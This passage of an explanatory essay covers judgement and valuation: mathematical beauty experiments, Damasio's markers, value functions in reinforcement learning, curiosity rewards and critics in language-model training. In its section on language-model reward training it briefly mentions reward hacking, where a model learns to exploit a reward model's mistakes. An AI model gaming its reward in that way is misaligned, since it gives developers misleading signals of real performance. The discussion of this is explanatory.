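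An injury shows what happens when a system loses a part the rest has come to rely on, but it doesn't show that nothing else could have done the job. In Damasio's theory, the job is to mark some options as better or worse before the reasoner has examined them all. He noted that Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess had also argued that decisions need some kind of marker, without specifying what it is in the brain. Maia and McClelland mentioned an alternative for unconscious learning, in which experience adjusts the strengths of connections in a network without any bodily signal.

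A machine's marker could likewise be a learned number. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has cited a patient like EVR in discussing what such numbers might do for machines. The number would have to be good enough for the situations the machine meets, including those where a promising option turns bad after nine good cards. Brain injuries show how much a person loses when such a marker fails, but they can't show whether the marker has to be felt.

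## 1990 to 2019: experiments on mathematical beauty

Poincaré thought the sense of beauty guides mathematicians much as Damasio thought bodily signals guide people in daily life, but Poincaré's evidence was his memories of his own discoveries. Since 1990, researchers have asked many people which theorems, equations and proofs they find beautiful, and have scanned the brains of a few of them.

### A poll of 24 theorems

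In 1988 David Wells, a writer and former mathematics teacher, invited readers of *The Mathematical Intelligencer*, a magazine for mathematicians, to score 24 theorems for beauty from 0 to 10. He reported the average scores from 68 replies in *Are these the most beautiful?* (Wells, 1990). He left out eight others, including one from a reader who gave every theorem 0 on the grounds that mathematics is a tool and beauty belongs to art.

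Euler's formula e^(iπ) = −1 came first, with 7.7. It connects three numbers that seem barely related: e (about 2.718), which comes up in the study of growth; π, which comes from circles; and i, the square root of −1. The theorem that there are infinitely many primes tied for second place, with 7.5, with Euler's rule that the corners and faces of a solid such as a cube add up to two more than its edges (8 + 6 = 12 + 2).

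Wells had included a formula by Srinivasa Ramanujan that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood had called supremely beautiful. It concerns p(n), the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers. For example, p(4) is 5, because 4 can be written as 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 or 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The formula implies that p(4), p(9), p(14) and so on are all multiples of 5, which is not obvious from the definition. To Wells's surprise, the formula tied for last place with an average score of 3.9, although one reader ranked it first and gave it a score of 12.

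Readers disagreed about much else. One took points off a theorem for having no simple proof, but Wells would have added points for its depth. Readers gave an average of 4.7 to the theorem that at any party two people know the same number of guests, but more than a quarter of them gave it at least 7. Another reader considered giving a theorem 10, decided it didn't excite him that much, and gave it 2. Wells concluded that it is at best a gross oversimplification to say that mathematicians mostly agree about beauty.

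He also suspected that some famous results did well because readers knew they were supposed to be beautiful. It is not always clear what the readers were scoring. The man who gave Ramanujan's formula 12 explained that his 10 for Euler's formula was for the whole of complex analysis, the branch of mathematics that formula belongs to.

### Beauty and simplicity

Many mathematicians associate beauty with simplicity, and economy was one of Hardy's criteria. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, tested the connection with 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students. Each rated how accurately 80 adjectives described a particular proof they had recently read or refereed. The table shows how strongly some of the ratings correlated with the rating for "beautiful". A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

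| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| pleasing | 0.68 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| deep | 0.53 |
| fruitful | 0.35 |
| explanatory | 0.20 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| difficult | 0.08 |
| ugly | −0.48 |

Simple proofs were therefore about as likely to be rated beautiful as complicated ones. Inglis and Aberdein also looked for groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. They found four, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Simple" belonged to the intricacy group, but its ratings fell when the others rose. The aesthetics group included "profound", "clever" and "innovative" as well as "beautiful", so it may measure admiration in general.

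The correlation between "enlightening" and "beautiful" gives some support to Rota's view that mathematicians call a proof beautiful when they mean that it enlightens them. But "pleasing" correlated more strongly with "beautiful" than "enlightening" did, which suggests that "beautiful" and "enlightening" do not mean the same thing.

If beauty and simplicity are unrelated, something else must explain why so many mathematicians have connected them. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so they come to mind first when someone tries to think of a beautiful one. They add that people are bad at explaining their own judgements. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. About three-quarters of the time, the participants did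 not notice the switch, and they often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. This is a good reason to be careful with Poincaré's account of why certain ideas came to him.

### Whether mathematicians agree

Each mathematician in the adjective study rated a different proof, so the study could not show whether they would agree about the same one. For a later study, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein chose a proof of Sylvester's theorem, which states that if a finite set of points does not lie on a single line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof ought to have done well, because it appears in Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler's collection of candidates for a book that Paul Erdős used to talk about, kept by God and containing the best proof of every theorem.

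The proof considers every line through at least two of the points, paired with each point not on that line, and picks the line and point that are closest together. Suppose the line contained three of the points. At least two of them would be on the same side of where the perpendicular from the chosen point meets the line, or one of them would be exactly there. The inner of those two would then be closer to a new line, drawn from the chosen point through the outer one, than the chosen point was to the old line. This contradicts the choice of the smallest distance, so the line contains only two of the points.

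Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, report that about 60 per cent of the 112 mathematicians in that study placed the proof below the midpoint of the aesthetic scale and about 32 per cent placed it above. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, report a repeat with 203 mathematicians, half of whom were told where the proof came from. Pure mathematicians who knew the source rated the proof more highly than those who did not. Applied mathematicians, who probably know the book less well, showed no such effect. So Wells was probably right that reputation affects the scores.

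Sa and colleagues suspected that the rating scales exaggerated the disagreement. Two teachers can rank the same essays in the same order even if one never gives more than 6 out of 10. The researchers showed people two equations at a time and asked which was more beautiful. Twenty-four British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British mathematics undergraduates each made 20 such choices, with the pairs drawn from a set of 20 equations.

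Sa and colleagues used these choices to calculate a score for each equation. As with Vampire's clause scores, if one equation scores d points higher than another, people are e^d times as likely to choose it. Among the British mathematicians, Euler's formula scored 2.39 and Pythagoras's theorem 0.76, so under the model they would prefer Euler's formula about five times out of six. Euler's formula came first in all three groups. The British mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.85 with those of the Chinese mathematicians and at 0.78 with those of the undergraduates.

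In a second study, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs, and their choices were nearly as consistent. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes came first.

This is good evidence of a shared taste, at least for the group averages, but it doesn't show how often two particular mathematicians would agree. The list also included some very famous equations, and Sa and colleagues did not ask who already knew them. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, so familiarity could explain some of the agreement.

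Shorter equations scored higher in all three groups, although the effect among the Chinese mathematicians could have been due to chance. Among the British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered an equation's score by about 0.9. This doesn't necessarily contradict the adjective study. An equation with few symbols looks simple but can take some knowledge to understand, as Euler's formula does, while a proof that a mathematician calls "simple" may just be easy.

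### Proofs, paintings and piano music

In *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, Johnson and Steinerberger (2019) asked whether people need mathematical training to have such a taste. About 300 Americans, recruited online, read four short mathematical arguments. One was the trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. The participants then rated how similar each argument was to each of four landscape paintings.

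The average answer was only 2.7 out of 10, but the answers were not random. For example, 37 per cent of people thought a view of Yosemite best matched an argument about an infinite series, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In a second study, another 300 people matched the same arguments to piano pieces, and agreed less.

Johnson and Steinerberger describe the agreement about paintings as very high, with a reliability of 0.93. But this figure is for the average of more than 230 people's answers, and averaging that many answers reveals even a weak shared tendency. The reliability figure implies that the typical correlation between two individuals was only about 0.05.

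People may also have given similar answers for reasons unrelated to beauty. In a pilot study, some people matched a painting of a group of bears with an argument that used a group of friends as its example. Johnson and Steinerberger removed that painting, but less obvious resemblances between the paintings and the arguments could have remained.

They therefore asked a third group to rate the paintings and the arguments separately for beauty and nine other qualities. Ratings for elegance, profundity and clarity best predicted the ratings for beauty in both. This is weaker evidence for a shared sense of beauty than it looks, because "elegant" is nearly a synonym for "beautiful". The paintings averaged between 7.3 and 8.5 for beauty, while no argument averaged more than 4.3, so most of these people apparently did not find the mathematics very beautiful.

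Mathematical training seemed to affect people's answers. In the music study, the answers of 28 Yale students taking mathematics courses correlated with those of online participants who had studied higher mathematics (0.60), but not clearly with those of the other online participants (0.13). For *The role of expertise in the aesthetic evaluation of mathematical equations* (2021), Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues had 20 mathematics students and 20 other students sort 64 equations by beauty. Both groups preferred equations they knew. The mathematics students agreed with one another more than the other students did, and only they tended to prefer shorter equations.

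### Equations in the scanner

Zeki, Romaya and colleagues (2014), in *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates*, looked for brain activity that accompanies the feeling of beauty. Fifteen young mathematicians from London colleges rated 60 formulae, and about two weeks later rated them again in a scanner as ugly, neutral or beautiful. Euler's formula again got the best ratings, and an infinite series by Ramanujan got the worst. On three occasions, someone gave a formula the top score at home and then called it ugly in the scanner.

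Part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which lies low in the front of the brain near the midline, was more active when the mathematicians looked at formulae they found more beautiful. Earlier studies had found activity in the same area when people looked at beautiful paintings or listened to beautiful music. The new result only just met the usual standard of statistical significance. Looking at formulae of any kind made this area less active than looking at a blank screen, but beautiful formulae reduced its activity less than others did.

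The beauty ratings might simply have reflected understanding, so a few days later the mathematicians rated how well they understood each formula, from 0 to 3. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.41. Of the 333 times someone claimed a profound understanding of a formula, they called it beautiful 205 times, neutral 97 times and ugly 31 times. Zeki and colleagues first used the understanding ratings to explain as much of the brain activity as they could, then found that the beauty ratings explained some of the remaining activity in the orbitofrontal area.

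So the activity there did not just reflect how well the mathematicians thought they understood a formula. It is less clear whether it was independent of how well they actually understood it. *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)* (Inglis, 2026) discusses whether people must fully understand a proof to appreciate its beauty. Kinnear and Inglis found that students' aesthetic ratings were related to how well they felt they understood, but hardly at all to how well they did when their understanding was tested. The mathematicians' understanding was also measured roughly, with a four-point rating made days later, so some of the effect of understanding may have remained in the beauty scores.

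### Why a shared brain area does not prove a shared faculty

The same general area of the brain is active when people find beauty in equations, paintings and music, but also when they get a drink they prefer or expect a reward. Nobody thinks enjoying a cola takes a sense of beauty, so the shared activity doesn't show that a single sense of beauty responds to all three. Similarly, a smoke alarm and a doorbell could use the same loudspeaker, and someone who measured only the loudspeaker might think they were one device.

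The scanner also can't distinguish individual nerve cells, because it divided the brain into cubes 3 mm across, each containing a very large number of them. Zeki and colleagues acknowledge that different cells within the area may respond to different kinds of beauty.

The scan also does not show whether this area helps to produce the judgement that a formula is beautiful or responds after other parts of the brain have produced it. Studying mathematicians with damage to the area would be a better test. EVR, the accountant who could not choose a restaurant, had lost much of it, but he was not a mathematician and his doctors were interested in other questions.

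The scan does support the more modest claim that these mathematicians' judgements of beauty involved activity in a brain area that also tracks how much people want or like things. All 14 who answered a questionnaire afterwards said beautiful equations gave them pleasure, happiness or satisfaction. Their judgements of beauty therefore seem to involve real liking, which is a valuation, and not just a habit of calling certain equations beautiful.

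### The aesthetic induction

In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister proposed that such liking comes from a process he called the aesthetic induction. Scientists notice which features successful theories have, and gradually come to find those features beautiful. If symmetrical theories keep passing their tests, scientists start to find symmetry beautiful and prefer the next symmetrical theory before anyone has tested it.

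Taste learned in this way would be useful as long as new problems resembled the old ones. Suppose that 8 of the last 10 symmetrical theories succeeded, compared with 3 of 10 others. Scientists then move to a new subject, where only 2 of the next 10 symmetrical theories succeed. Symmetrical theories have now succeeded 10 times out of 20, which still looks better than 3 out of 10, so the scientists would go on preferring them even though four out of five fail in the new subject.

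Something like this happened in astronomy. Astronomers had used circles successfully for about two thousand years, and Galileo still believed in circular orbits even after Kepler had shown that ellipses fit the planets' motions better. It also tended to happen when Vampire applied its learned ranking to an unfamiliar collection of problems.

Wells gives an example that fits McAllister's theory. According to an 1849 article, geometers once regarded perspective projection as a kind of swindle that offended their ideas of elegance. It later became a standard and much admired method. But geometers may have come to admire it because they got used to it, rather than because it was successful. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a method that was common but unsuccessful. If people still came to find it beautiful, familiarity would be enough to explain the change.

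A result can also seem less beautiful once the reason for it is obvious. The French writer François Le Lionnais thought that Euler's formula had lost much of its charm in this way. Wells's readers evidently disagreed, although several gave the formula low marks.

Todd's suspicion that such judgements are really epistemic applies here too. But McAllister's theory can still hold if scientists first notice which features go with success and later come to enjoy those features for their own sake.

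### Beauty as a guide in physics

Physicists have relied on beauty more openly than most scientists. In 1939 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, advised physicists to aim mainly for mathematical beauty, and to choose it over simplicity when the two conflict.

Zeki and colleagues cite the mathematician Hermann Weyl as someone whose trust in beauty succeeded. In 1918 Weyl proposed a theory that united gravity and electromagnetism by letting an object's length depend on the path it had travelled. Einstein admired the theory but pointed out that under it, atoms of the same element would give off different colours of light depending on their history, and they don't. Weyl reportedly said that when he had to choose between the true and the beautiful, he usually chose the beautiful. In the late 1920s physicists found that his mathematics worked if it described the phase of a quantum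 wave (roughly, how far the wave is through its cycle) instead of length. The same idea now underlies the standard theory of particles.

This is an impressive case, but Einstein's objection was correct. Weyl's sense of beauty led him to both a valuable piece of mathematics and a false theory of lengths, and it took new physics to separate them. People also remember Weyl's idea because it eventually worked, just as Hadamard listed attractive problems that had turned out to be useful.

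The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that the search for beauty had misled physicists in her field. Her main example was supersymmetry, the idea that every known kind of particle has an undiscovered partner. Many physicists thought it was too beautiful to be wrong and expected the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to find some of the partners, but it had found none by the time she wrote.

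A defender of supersymmetry can reply that beauty was not the only argument for it. If correct, it would explain why the Higgs boson is so light and provide a candidate for dark matter. Hossenfelder considers the first argument aesthetic too, since the boson's mass is puzzling only to someone who thinks certain numbers in a theory look unnatural.

A better reply is that physicists have to choose which theories to work on before there is evidence, and that beauty is a reasonable guide if it has worked before. This supports using beauty to decide what to test, but not believing a theory because it is beautiful or continuing to trust beauty after the tests have gone badly. If McAllister is right, physicists learned to value symmetry from the successes of twentieth-century physics, and the results from Geneva are a reason to value it a little less.

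### One faculty, several, or a learned predictor

The experiments best fit a mixed answer. Liking an equation and liking a painting may share a late stage in the brain, where it assigns value, while people learn separately what to like in each. The effects of training support the idea of separate learning. In *The Biological Basis of Mathematical Beauty* (2018), a follow-up to the scanning study, Zeki and his co-authors wrote that only people versed in mathematics can experience the beauty of its formulae. Agreement between British and Chinese mathematicians does not show that their taste is inborn, because both groups learned much of the same mathematics.

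These experiments barely test whether beauty predicts success. In the adjective study, ratings of "beautiful" and "fruitful" had a correlation of 0.35, but the same person gave both ratings at the same time, and a mathematician who admires a proof may well expect it to be fruitful. The equations and proofs were also finished, and most of the equations were already in textbooks, whereas Poincaré's claim was about ideas that nobody had checked yet. To test his claim, mathematicians would have to rate the beauty of their ideas before they knew which ones worked, including the ideas they later abandoned.

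## From 1988: reward, curiosity and learned value functions in machines

Poincaré believed that mathematicians can sense which ideas are promising before checking them. Computer scientists have built machines that learn to make similar forecasts, expressed as numbers.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Its designers decide what earns a reward. In chess, they might give 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The agent could then play forty moves before learning anything, and a loss would not show which move caused it.

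A value function makes this easier. It is a learned estimate of the reward to be expected from a given situation, available before the outcome is known. In chess, leaving draws aside, it is the estimated chance of winning. In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out a general method for learning such estimates, temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the one that follows it. The error in the first estimate is

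r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward received on the way, V(now) and V(next) are the two estimates, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a program playing a game estimates its chance of winning at 0.6, then loses a piece and estimates it at 0.3. No reward has arrived yet, so r is 0, and with γ at 1 the error is 0 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. If the program corrects a tenth of each error, it would lower its estimate for the earlier position from 0.6 to 0.57. If it often reached that position and then lost the piece, the estimate would keep falling, and so would the estimates for the positions that led there. The program can learn all this without finishing a game.

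The method corrects one guess with another, so it can spread mistakes. If the player gave up the piece as part of a winning plan she had not yet understood, 0.3 was too low, and the method should not have changed the earlier estimate. Later estimates and the final result would eventually correct the error.

Brains may do something similar. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that some dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the error in Sutton's formula. They fire when a monkey gets an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, they fire at the light instead, and they go quiet if the juice doesn't come.

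An estimate of 0.3 is only a forecast until a program uses it to choose moves, when it becomes a valuation. A spectator who didn't care who won could make the same forecast, and the player's opponent would be glad of it.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. A typical position in Go allows about 250 moves, so no computer can follow every line of play to the end. AlphaGo relied partly on a learned valuation of positions instead.

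AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a position. Its search looked ahead along the promising moves, estimated the value of the resulting positions, and favoured the moves that led to the best ones. DeepMind trained the second network on 30 million positions from games AlphaGo had played against itself, using the final result of each game as the target. This network was therefore a value function, although DeepMind did not train it by Sutton's method.

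In the second game AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Some commentators took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be very strong. AlphaGo had narrowed the possibilities to a few good ones before examining them, which Poincaré thought only feeling could do.

### Compression progress

An agent cannot learn a value function until it receives some reward. Many designers therefore add a reward for exploring, which they call curiosity. The name describes the resulting behaviour, and designers need not assume that the agent feels curious.

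Schmidhuber (2008) set out the best-known theory of such rewards in *Driven by Compression Progress*. A learner that finds a pattern in its past observations can store them in fewer bits. For example, Newton's law of gravity allows a shorter description of many falling apples. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the learner in proportion to the bits it saves each time its model improves.

The table applies this to three data streams, with invented figures. The last column gives the reward for surprise alone, which one can measure as the number of bits the improved model uses to encode another batch from the same stream.

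| Stream | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward for progress | Reward for surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable, such as an unfamiliar style of music | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| Random, such as static on a screen | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Already known, such as a dark room | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that seeks surprise will prefer static to music, even though it learns nothing from static. If it seeks progress instead, it will choose music and lose interest once it can't compress it any further.

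Whether data looks random depends on the learner. A program that only counts how often digits follow one another would find no pattern in the digits of π, yet a short program can generate all of them. A learner able to discover that short program would earn a huge reward from digits that give the first program little or none.

Schmidhuber used the same idea to explain beauty. He thought that, among comparable things, an observer finds most beautiful the one with the shortest description, given what the observer already knows. He defined interest as the rate at which that description is shrinking, so a thing can stay beautiful after it has become boring. He cited mathematicians' liking for short proofs, but the experiments on mathematical beauty give his account of beauty mixed support, since people preferred shorter equations but not simpler proofs. His account of interest seems more plausible,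 and would explain why François Le Lionnais thought Euler's formula had lost its charm once the reason for it was obvious. Schmidhuber's own evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as noticing that he grinned whenever he improved at juggling. He suggested experiments to test whether pleasure peaks when predictions are improving fastest.

He wanted designers to build in curiosity because a learner could need an enormous amount of computation to discover for itself that exploring is useful. He did not argue that intelligence requires built-in curiosity, since in theory a sufficiently general learner would make that discovery.

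### The noisy television

In 1990 Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious program for its prediction errors, assuming optimistically that large errors would lead to learning. The program could get stuck on noise, which stays unpredictable, so in 1991 he rewarded improvement in its predictions instead. Many later researchers still rewarded errors, because errors are easier to measure than improvement.

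Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried this in 54 environments, most of them video games, giving the agents no reward except surprise. In about three-quarters of the 48 Atari games, one version of the agent scored more points than an agent acting at random. An agent in Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. But in a few games, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggested that curiosity works so well in games because designers arrange games to keep showing the player something new.

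The researchers then had agents find their way through a maze of nine rooms, with a reward only at the goal. Agents with curiosity usually learned to reach the goal every time, while those without it never got there. The researchers then added a television to the maze and let the agent change the channel at random, a trap that people had often discussed as a thought experiment. Learning became drastically slower, though some agents still mastered the maze.

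*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found a similar partial trap. An agent rewarded for novelty spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent that was only trying to reach a goal, even after finding the goal. But the television lowered the novelty-seeking agent's success rate by only about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent.

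Rewarding improvement avoids the problem in principle, but improvement is hard to measure because a single prediction may be better or worse by luck. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trained a second network to estimate how large the error would have been before the latest round of learning, and rewarded the agent for the drop from that estimate to the current error. If the old model's expected error on a scene was 5 and the new model's error is 3, the reward is 2. On static, both errors stay at about 5, so the reward averages 0. Hou and colleagues reported that their agent explored more of a noisy maze than competing agents did. They also cited evidence that people track their own learning progress when they explore.

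Each of these formulas ranks experiences and steers the agent accordingly, so each is a valuation in the thin sense. Even a capable learner can end up watching static if it is given the wrong formula.

### Byrnes on valence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a signal of this kind governs human thought from moment to moment. He calls it valence, meaning a control signal, not the pleasantness of a feeling. In *Valence series 1: Introduction* (2023), he gives the example of someone who thinks, "I could open the window right now". If the signal is positive, the thought stays and may lead to action. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and produces another, partly at random. He compares this to a bacterium that swims straight while things are going well and otherwise tumbles off in a new direction.

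The signal is partly a reward and partly a value function. Pain makes it negative directly, whereas the thought of walking to a shop for sweets can make it positive because of the sweets to come. The signal need not involve pleasure or displeasure. Someone solving an equation may consider subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help and move on, without finding the idea unpleasant. On Byrnes's account, dropping the idea requires a negative signal, so the selection of thoughts could always depend on valuation yet involve very little emotion.

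Byrnes admits that, as he defines valence, it is almost a tautology to say that people do something exactly when the thought of doing it has positive valence. If someone dreads the dentist but goes anyway, some other part of the thought must have outweighed the dread. Hume's "calm passions" were hard to refute for the same reason. Byrnes's claim that one particular signal in the brain plays this role, however, could be false. A reader who had spent a research career on dopamine thought the theory fitted what is known, but said the evidence was not enough to establish it.

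Byrnes uses the signal to explain brainstorming. A person who wants to open a coconut keeps the thought "and then the coconut is open" in mind while considering ways to open it. Byrnes assumes that the valence of a whole thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. Suppose the open coconut contributes +5 and the effort of fetching a rock contributes −1. The total is +4, so the person keeps thinking about rocks.

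Suppose an engineer tries to imagine how her design might fail. A clever idea about a weak hinge contributes +1, but the thought "and then it breaks" contributes −5. The total is −4, so she tends to drop the idea and think about something else. The mechanism that helps people find ways to get what they want also makes it hard for them to look for reasons they might be wrong. Byrnes thinks this is a large part of motivated reasoning, the habit of arguing towards a conclusion one welcomes.

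People still can't believe whatever they like. Someone who hopes to find a full wallet but opens an empty one will believe it is empty, because what people see corrects their predictions. But what they want affects where they look, what they read and how long they consider an objection. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues allow a person's interests to govern which questions they ask, but not how they answer them. If Byrnes is right, people find it hard to keep the two apart, because when they choose their questions, they also choose much of their evidence.

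### Objections, and whether machines would share the bias

One reader objected that the brain seems better at imagining disasters than successes, and that worry is central to thinking rather than a minor exception. Byrnes had discussed a parent who keeps picturing accidents when their child is late home. He attributes such thoughts to involuntary attention, a separate mechanism like the one that makes an itch hard to ignore. This is reasonable, since a loud bang also draws attention without being valued, but it means that valence does not select every thought.

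Another reader doubted that valences add up, because a person who hates an enemy may love the thought of the enemy's defeat, even though that thought includes the enemy. In a passage of *Valence & Normativity* that he rewrote in June 2026, Byrnes (2023) replies that only the brain's learned guess about valence is roughly a sum, and that innate drives can override the guess. This explains the example but makes the theory harder to test, since an override could explain almost any exception.

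Byrnes suspects that advanced AI will share the bias. If a machine can use its goals to direct its own thinking, its goals will affect which considerations it examines. If it can't, as he thought was true of GPT-4, he doubted that it would ever do innovative science as well as people. Machines have since proved major theorems, which would count against him if those machines couldn't direct their thinking in this way. But many newer language models learn from rewards how to direct their reasoning, so they may have this ability.

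A reader answered that designers could adjust how an AI assesses its thoughts so that it valued finding flaws while looking for them. Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that this would not work. He thought planning and looking for problems are too mixed together for a programmer to separate, and that a machine would do better to learn good habits of thought, as people do.

AlphaGo is evidence for the reader's view. On its opponent's turns, its search favours the moves that are worst for AlphaGo, and it examines them as readily as its own best moves. This is easy in Go because the rules settle whose turn it is. An engineer with a new design has no such rule for when to start thinking like an opponent, so Byrnes could still be right about less orderly problems.

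Another suggestion was to reward an AI only for good forecasts, so that it would want accuracy. Byrnes liked this as one motive among several, but not as the only one. An AI rewarded this way might still neglect questions that earn it no reward, though it would gain nothing from wishful thinking about the questions that do.

### Sutskever on emotions

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, connected emotions with value functions in a November 2025 podcast interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described a man with brain damage who could still solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks. The man sounds like EVR, although Sutskever described him as feeling nothing at all. Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into the human value function, and that people may need them to be effective.

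He thought emotions are useful because they are simple. A complicated guide may work very well in the conditions it was made for, but a simple one works tolerably in many, including a modern world unlike the one in which emotions evolved. He gave hunger as an example of a guide that now often fails, because food is plentiful. He also pointed to teenagers, who learn to drive in about ten hours and can sense how badly they are driving without anyone grading each turn of the wheel.

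Yet Sutskever told Patel that anything a machine can do with a value function it can do without one, "just more slowly".

A value function can make learning much faster. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and only one sequence of choices earns the reward. A learner that guesses at random and receives feedback only at the end needs about a million attempts on average to succeed. If a perfect value function identified each wrong choice immediately, the learner would succeed after at most 40 choices. With 100 steps, random guessing would take about 10³⁰ attempts, so the learner would in practice never succeed.

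Real learners do better than random guessing, and real value functions are far from perfect. A learned value function also depends on reward. In the nine-room maze, the agent without curiosity had a value function but never received the reward needed to train it. Curiosity helped by supplying another reward.

Sutskever's claim is therefore about learned estimates of reward, not reward itself. A reinforcement learner that received the same reward for everything would have no basis for changing its behaviour. It needs some valuation, though this can be a single number given at the end of the task.

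### Reward in language-model training

Language models first learn to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning to make them more helpful or better at solving problems. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, usually with the same formula that Suda used for clauses. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. The people who compared the answers were making value judgements, but the reward model can score answers without making any itself.

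For mathematics and programming, a simple program can often check the final answer instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way in January 2025, rewarding correct answers and the right format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons for rejecting the alternatives. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because a language model may learn to exploit their mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. It tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate one was correct. It also tried a search guided by a learned value function, roughly as in AlphaGo, but could not train that function well enough.

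DeepSeek's method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. According to *A Brief Overview* (2026), it scores each answer by comparing its reward with those of the rest of the group, then applies that score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model becomes more likely to produce every token of a correct answer, including any false start, and less likely to produce the tokens of a wrong answer, even if its first half was sound. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

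Learned value functions, also called critics, can give credit more precisely. They were once standard in training language models, as *Le Critique* (2026) notes, but many developers gave them up. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard methods now give every token the same credit, based on the final reward, because most researchers consider critics too inaccurate. Tests in *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) give good reason for this distrust. On tasks with many actions, critics were little better than chance at telling which of two actions was better when the end of the task was far off, which is when an early warning would save the most work.

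Several groups tried to bring critics back in 2026. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that critics could still be useful in training but were dropped because they were poor, and it proposes a stronger kind. Wen and colleagues use a critic only on problems where it has proved accurate, and have it judge stretches of 10,000 tokens at a time. Where possible, they also give it a correct solution, which makes its task more like marking with an answer sheet. *VIMPO* (2026) derives separate credit for each token from the language model itself, without training a second network.

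*FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tests efficiency fairly directly. Its method generates extra attempts from the points where the critic would learn most from them. With the same amount of generated text per training step, it scored 55.4 on an information-search test, against 48.2 for the best competing method. This fits Sutskever's view that value functions save effort, although it doesn't show whether the competing method would have caught up with more training.

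The leading American companies publish little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't tell how many of those models learned with critics. Sutskever said that value functions might already be in use.

A model trained without a critic may still learn to make valuations. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero began to stop partway through a problem and reconsider its approach, without being rewarded for doing so. Answers that abandon a hopeless approach are more often correct, so training on final results can teach a model to recognise when an approach is hopeless.

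### Whether predicting the next word is valuing

A language model trained only to predict text is a harder case. Its designers built a valuation into the training procedure by counting accurate predictions as better than inaccurate ones, but it does not follow that the model itself values anything.

Suppose the model reads records of chess games between beginners and reaches a position where 60 per cent of them make a move that cuts their chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. If the model predicts well, it gives that move a probability of 60 per cent, because it ranks moves by how likely they are, not by how good they are. A player who values winning would avoid the move.

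Byrnes also distinguishes prediction from valence in the brain. A person lying in bed can predict equally well what will happen if he gets up and what will happen if he stays, and only valence determines which he does. Schmidhuber similarly pointed out that a system that only finds patterns in the data it receives does not choose that data, whereas a scientist has to choose experiments. A pure predictor does not decide what to observe or try to bring anything about, which are the two things the agents in the maze needed a reward for.

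The model does learn a lot about values, however. Knowing what a player or writer thinks is good helps it predict a grandmaster's next move, or how a review with a sarcastic first line will end. If someone continues a grandmaster's game by playing the moves the model predicts, the result can look just like the play of someone who wants to win. Patel asked whether learning from text might already give models something like a value function, and Sutskever answered that it could, but that this was not certain. Later training with rewards can then turn this knowledge of values into choices.

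### Sutskever's own taste

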